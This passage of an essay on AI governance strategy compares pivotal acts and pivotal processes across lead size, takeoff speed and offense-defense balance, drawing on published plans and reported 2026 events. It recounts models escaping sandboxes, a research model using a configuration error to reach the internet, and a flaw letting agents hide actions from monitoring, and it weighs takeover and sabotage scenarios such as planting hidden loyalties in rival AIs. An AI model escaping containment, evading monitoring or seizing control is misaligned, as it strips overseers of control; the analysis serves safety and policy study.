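The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators in, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. METR's investigation inside Anthropic that autumn was an early example of such access.

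Companies also paused some of their training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI suspended one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic wrote on August 31 that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

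OpenAI paused again on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause lasted 11 days and covered the training and internal use of its most advanced models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their own sandboxes. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, which OpenAI repaired before it resumed on October 1.

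The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

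These pauses probably made the companies' own systems safer, but they had little effect on the field's speed. Eleven days is 13% of the typical twelve-week lead between companies, so a leader can pause that long without losing its place. The ten-year delay in Plan A is more than 300 times as long as an eleven-day pause. OpenAI also decided for itself when to pause and when to resume.

### What governments did

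On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

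Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, reporting an agreement on minimum guardrails, but gives no terms, so it is hard to know what either side promised. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

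On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also rejected the kind of agreement that Plan A requires. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that he opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain AI and said the United States would not allow it. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and did not want to destroy its potential, though he conceded it had some bad elements and needed care. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Their positions fit the pattern that the lagging country has more to gain from an agreement.

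Alexander takes the economic objection to a slowdown seriously, and thinks that holding back technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make. But he expects AI short of superintelligence to make the economy at least double in some years of the 2030s, so he thinks even the slow path would be much faster than most opponents of a slowdown expect. Someone who doubts those growth forecasts has less reason to accept a slowdown.

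### Is this a pivotal process?

The events of 2026 resemble the start of the process Critch described. Companies revealed alarming capabilities and accidents, outsiders noticed, and within months the two leading powers agreed to warn each other of incidents. Many actors took part, and no one tried to disable a rival.

But a pivotal process has to end the acute risk period, and none of these steps would stop a developer that chose to go ahead. A company can end its pause or ignore the accord, and the dialogue doesn't require either country to limit what it builds. The November chip rule is the main measure with legal force, and it lengthens the American lead without slowing American companies. A joint slowdown would require Washington to accept limits too, but so far it has only been willing to impose them on its rival.

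The talks are also slow compared with the technology. In the eight weeks between the September agreement and the Shenzhen meeting, the two governments went from agreeing to talk to making a promise about military decisions. If capability doubles every four months, the best systems became about 1.4 times as capable in that time.

Governments could still take a first step toward verification without accepting any limit on AI. The United States already licenses many chip exports, and Alexander describes Plan A's control of the chip supply as a tighter version of this, with both countries taking part in the audits. The monitoring equipment is more urgent because it would take one or two years to develop. Governments that want to be able to sign such a deal in 2029 have to start paying for the equipment by 2027 or 2028, before they know whether they will need it.

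## Which strategy fits which combination of lead, speed and balance?

Neither a pivotal act nor a pivotal process suits every situation. A company with a twelve-week lead can't finish an act that takes seven months before its rivals catch up, and a government that needs 18 months to pass a law can't keep up with AI whose capabilities double every month. Several writers have tried to match strategies to situations. Three of the most developed attempts are useful, but none varies lead size, takeoff speed and offense–defense balance separately.

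### Three published maps

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much political will exists to prevent an AI takeover and how much time this allows for safety work. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides ten years and a slow, controlled takeoff. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, only a small team with limited computing power works on safety, inside a company that mostly doesn't support it. In Plan E, almost nobody tries to prevent a takeover. Greenblatt estimates the risk of a takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

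Plan A's ten years come from rivals agreeing to slow down, not from one developer being ten years ahead, so the time in these plans is not always a lead. Greenblatt treats takeoff speed as something political will can change, and does not sort the plans by offense–defense balance.

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, describe eight possible worlds in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The worlds differ in whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the lead. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, the United States might have to consider a second Manhattan Project. If copying is hard and China is not racing, the United States could slow down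 for safety. If copying is easy and China is racing, they recommend preparing US computer networks, biosecurity and infrastructure for attacks. If copying is easy and China is not racing, the United States gets a "fleeting unipolar window", which it could use to block others or strengthen defenses. In the four worlds without superintelligence, the contest is more about getting AI into wide use.

Sullivan and Feldman cover how long a lead lasts, but not how large it is at the start. They ask whether superintelligence will arrive, but not how fast, though they think even a narrow lead could be decisive if it does. They treat better defenses as something to invest in, without asking whether attackers might win anyway.

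*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI projects, and probably use them eventually. In the US National Project, the US government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. In Light-Touch, private companies keep developing AI with little regulation, much as they did in 2025. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold one another back by threatening to damage rival projects. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for four dangers, including lock-in, a lasting tyranny or other harmful arrangement that people can't undo.

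| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* discusses the lead, the speed and the balance, but gives each scenario only one set of ratings. Its table therefore rates the US National Project as equally dangerous whether the American lead is three months or three years. The paper recommends Off Switch and Halt, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeated this recommendation in April.

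A fourth map, the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, has five scenarios that differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or several dominate. It doesn't use the offense–defense balance as a main variable either.

### The eight combinations

The next table combines all three variables. A large lead is 18 months and a small one is three months. Capability doubles every month in a fast takeoff and every year in a slow one. Most estimates of the doubling time in recent years are between three and seven months. Attack has the advantage if a few reckless developers or users could cause a catastrophe before defenders could protect nearly everything. The verdicts are judgments, and a particular act or law could be an exception.

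| Lead | Takeoff | Advantage | Is an act possible? | Is a process viable? | What is most likely to fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Slow | Defense | Hardly, because rivals can protect themselves | Yes, with time to spare | The leader races on and wastes its lead |
| Large | Slow | Attack | Perhaps for a major state | Yes, if it restricts access to dangerous AI | The restrictions, as AI gets cheaper |
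| Large | Fast | Defense | Yes, but with less need for one | Yes, if the leader pauses and shares its defenses | Control of the leader's AI, or of the leader |
| Large | Fast | Attack | Yes, more than anywhere else | Only if the leader spends its lead on it | Alignment, or secrecy before the act |
| Small | Slow | Defense | No | Yes | Adoption by the slowest organizations |
| Small | Slow | Attack | No | Yes, if almost every country joins | Agreement, because of one holdout or leak |
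| Small | Fast | Defense | No, for lack of time | Only if defenses spread within weeks | Adoption by most organizations |
| Small | Fast | Attack | Probably not, for lack of time | Probably not, unless most of it is ready beforehand | Both strategies |

With a small lead and a slow takeoff, the leader's AI is only 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. This is close to the future Christiano expects, in which nobody can dominate and many measures together reduce the risk. Those measures can be mostly protective if defense has the advantage, but if attack does, governments also have to limit who can build or use dangerous AI. Sullivan and Feldman think the shared danger of uncontrolled proliferation could make a deal between the United States and China more likely. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A of *AI 2040* would deliberately create a small lead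 and a slow takeoff by slowing progress and letting several companies in several countries reach similar levels.

A large lead in a slow takeoff leaves the most time for persuasion, but the lead may not last. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was not racing, China would probably start racing almost immediately.

The case for an act is strongest with a large lead, a fast takeoff and an advantage for attack. If the doubling continued for all 18 months of the lead, the leader's AI would be about 260,000 times as capable as its rival's, and waiting would be dangerous because the rival could soon cause a catastrophe. Yet even here an act could go wrong in many ways. Barnett and Scher list seven for the US National Project:

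- The American lead is too small.
- Dangerous AI reaches terrorists or rogue states.
- War breaks out.
- Progress stops for lack of computing power or better methods.
- The AI is misaligned.
- Superintelligence provides no decisive advantage, for example because it can't prevent nuclear retaliation.
- The government abuses its power, or is unwilling to take the necessary steps.

If the project had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each of the seven failures, it would have a 48% chance of avoiding them all. At 80% each, that chance would fall to 21%.

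The forum post *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* notes that, according to Barnett and Scher, Off Switch and Halt depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways. But a plan's chance of success also depends on how likely each condition is to hold. A plan with one condition that has a 10% chance of holding is less likely to work than a plan with seven that each have an 80% chance. The consequences of failure matter too. If countries fail to agree on an off switch, they may be no worse off than before, while several of the ways the National Project could fail would themselves be catastrophes.

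### Would rivals let the leader finish?

A large lead also gives rivals the strongest reason for the preventive sabotage described earlier. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Barnett and Scher's Threat of Sabotage scenario is similar. They point out that it is stable only if

time to notice a dangerous project + time to sabotage it < time the project needs to gain a decisive advantage.

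Suppose a secret project needs its AI to double in capability six times to gain such an advantage, and rivals need nine months to notice and sabotage it. If capability doubles every year, the project takes six years and the rivals can easily stop it. If capability doubles every month, the project finishes in six months, before the rivals can act. The threat of sabotage therefore works best against slow projects, which diplomacy also has time to stop.

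The threat also depends on AI projects being secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but open enough for foreign governments to observe and sabotage them. Barnett and Scher think both conditions are plausible as long as the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips. If a small amount of extra training could make an existing model dangerous, rivals would have much less warning. Countries could make the standoff more stable by letting others monitor their projects or by dismantling some of their own data centers, but it would then begin to resemble an agreed off switch.

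### What speed does to a short lead

A fast takeoff makes a short lead more powerful without making it any longer. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a careful act takes some multiple of the capability that makes AI dangerous. If the leader can start its final tests and preparations only once it has that capability, then

lead needed = doubling time × log₂(multiple) + time for the act.

The logarithm gives the number of doublings, which is one for a multiple of two and two for a multiple of four. The table uses the seven-month act described earlier.

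| Capability doubles every | Lead needed if the act takes twice the dangerous capability | Lead needed if it takes four times |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 8 months | 9 months |
| 4 months | 11 months | 15 months |
| Year | 19 months | 31 months |

Faster progress shortens the wait for a strong enough system, so the necessary lead falls from 31 months to nine. But the lead can't fall below the seven months that the act itself takes, so a three-month lead is too short at any speed. If making the system trustworthy takes another six months, the necessary lead is six months longer at every speed.

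An advantage for attack can even lengthen the necessary lead. If it lowers the capability level needed for a catastrophe more than the level needed for a careful act, the multiple between the two rises. Sotala's argument suggests this might happen.

Faster AI progress hurts defenders more than it helps the leader. If the share of unprotected systems halves every six months, a three-month head start gives defenders time to protect 29% of them, however fast AI improves. Protecting 90% takes about 20 months, and in that time capability grows about threefold if it doubles every year and a millionfold if it doubles every month. Progress would probably slow before then, but even a small part of that growth could make the early repairs useless.

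### When both strategies fail

The worst combination is a small lead, a fast takeoff and an advantage for offense. If the leader is three months ahead and capability doubles every month, its AI is eight times as capable as its rival's and might be able to do enormous damage to other projects. But by the formula, a careful act needs at least eight months, and the rival can cause a catastrophe after three.

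The leader could act anyway and skip most of the tests. If it needs one month to reach the necessary capability and another to carry out the act, that leaves one month for testing and preparation that should take six. A failed attempt would alert its rivals just as they were about to get equally dangerous systems, and might provoke a nuclear-armed state.

A process that starts from nothing would do no better. Few legislatures could pass a law in three months, and most systems would still be unprotected. The leader could pause and call for help, but pausing for more than three months would mean losing the lead to someone who might not pause.

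Either strategy would have to be mostly finished before the takeoff. In the example, the leader could stay within three months if it had already prepared the act and done half of the testing on earlier systems. Even then it would have no time to spare, and tests on weaker systems would be poor evidence about the system that had to carry out the act. The preparations would also have to be secret and would bring all the harms Critch described.

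Governments can prepare a process openly. If they had already installed monitoring equipment in the large data centers and agreed on what would trigger a shutdown, they would only have to decide on one and carry it out. Barnett and Scher stress that building an off switch doesn't commit anyone to using it. Countries that doubt the danger of misaligned AI could still want one to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* argues that in such a dire situation, the most useful thing to do is prepare for the unlikely case that political will appears suddenly. That advice is sound for this combination, because monitoring equipment takes a year or two to develop and it would be too late to start once the takeoff began.

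Even a completed off switch might not be enough. It would probably miss a project that needed only a few unregistered chips, and governments weeks from superintelligence might refuse to use it. But it would give them an option they could not create in three months.

### Four endings for a company slightly ahead

AI safety researchers who have worked out Plan C in more detail assume that a responsible company has a lead of 1 to 12 months. They sketch four ways the company could prevent anyone from creating a misaligned superintelligence. In all four, it has already handed most of its research and strategy to its own AIs, so its alignment methods must have worked well enough for that.

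The gentlest strategy is for the company to share its alignment solution. If the method takes little extra effort to use, competitors have good reason to adopt it, and the world ends up with many aligned AIs. Even a one-month lead could be long enough, since a company can publish a method in a day. But an aligned AI that obeys a malicious owner is still dangerous, so sharing the solution is much safer if defense has the advantage.

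If the method is expensive, competitors that are racing hard will probably not use it and may well lose control of their AIs. The company could then try to outrace them. It would have to pay for safety while they did not, and

time until a rival catches up = lead ÷ share of speed lost to safety.

With a three-month lead, a company that gives up a tenth of its speed stays ahead for 30 months, and one that gives up half stays ahead for six. Six months is a long time if capability doubles every month, but in a slow takeoff the company would lose its lead long before it was strong enough to contain a rival's rogue AI.

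The company could instead ask the government to regulate its rivals, either by barring them from building such AI or by making everyone use the expensive method. This is the ending closest to a pivotal process. It requires a government that can act before the lead runs out, and it is most promising when the closest competitors are in the same country. It would not restrict foreign developers unless other governments joined.

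In the last ending, sabotage, the company might hack its rivals, plant hidden loyalties in their AIs, or even take over the world. This is a pivotal act by a private company, with the usual problems of time and retaliation. Near the top of the one-to-12-month range, a fast takeoff might give the company enough time. Near the bottom, it could at most share its solution or ask for regulations that the government had already drafted.

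### How bad is the alternative?

People who agree about the lead, the speed and the balance can still choose different strategies if they disagree about how likely a disaster is without drastic action. That likelihood was one of the two cruxes that came up in the discussion under Critch's post.

An act is better than doing nothing if

chance the AI is aligned × chance the act works with aligned AI > chance of avoiding disaster by default.

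But both sides of this comparison are lower if alignment is hard. The next table uses invented numbers for a large lead, a fast takeoff and an advantage for attack, the combination in which an act is most feasible. The leader's AI has a 90% chance of being aligned if alignment is easy and 10% if it is hard. An act with an aligned AI works half the time, and any other act ends in disaster. An attempt at a global halt succeeds 20% of the time, and a successful halt prevents disaster 80% of the time. If the attempt fails, the world returns to its default course.

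| Chance of avoiding disaster | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Default course | 70% | 3% |
| Pivotal act | 45% | 5% |
| Attempt at a global halt | 72% | 18% |

If alignment is easy, a pivotal act is much worse than the default course. If alignment is hard, a pivotal act is slightly better than the default, but trying for a halt is better still because it doesn't require a trustworthy superintelligence. This helps explain why MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, now recommends an international halt.

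The result depends on how politically feasible a halt is. If an attempt at a halt had only a 2% chance of success, it would avoid disaster 4.5% of the time when alignment is hard, slightly less often than the act. The attempt might also do harm by slowing only the careful developers. When alignment is easy, trying for a halt would be worse than doing nothing if a failed attempt lowered the default chance of avoiding disaster from 70% to 60%.

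With a small lead, a slow takeoff and an advantage for defense, a pivotal act would almost certainly fail, so it would be a poor choice even for someone who thought the default course was 97% likely to end in disaster.

How much a few extra months help also depends on how hard alignment is. If AI sped up safety research tenfold, Plan C's two to nine months would equal between 20 months and seven and a half years of research at the old pace, Plan B's three years would equal up to 30, and Plan A's ten years would equal 100. A company with a nine-month lead might then finish if alignment takes another five years of research at the old pace, but only Plan A is long enough if it takes 50. Greenblatt concludes that people should work mainly on advancing Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. Barnett and Scher think that alignment may take decades and that developers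 in a race would solve only the easiest problems.

Andrea Miotti of the London organization ControlAI finds a similar split among experts. Some believe that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI could overcome everyone else's defenses with little effort, which is a reason to want to be first. Others believe that humanity would probably lose control of superintelligence, which makes being first worthless. Still others expect AI to take over many jobs without transforming the world so completely, so they have little reason to want either a pivotal act or a halt.

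### Choosing without knowing

Nobody can be sure which combination will apply. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that governments test each policy against the world they consider most likely, then check how it would do in the most dangerous worlds and whether governments could reverse it.

Better security for model weights does well on this test because it preserves a lead, gives defenders more time and, as Barnett and Scher note, is useful for both a national project and a halt. A secret plan to disable rivals does badly because it is useful only when the lead is large and, usually, takeoff is fast. If the plan leaks, it can also make a pivotal process harder under any of the eight combinations.

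A project that aims for dominance can also reduce the damage it would do if its assumptions were wrong. Barnett and Scher reject such projects, but suggest that one would be safer if it aimed at a specific strategic capability instead of superintelligence, since a weaker AI might be enough. They also think a national project could change course and work toward a halt. This might be easier for one project than for many separate companies, because fewer developers would have to stop. But the people in charge would have to notice the danger in time, and might have to give up the power they had gained.
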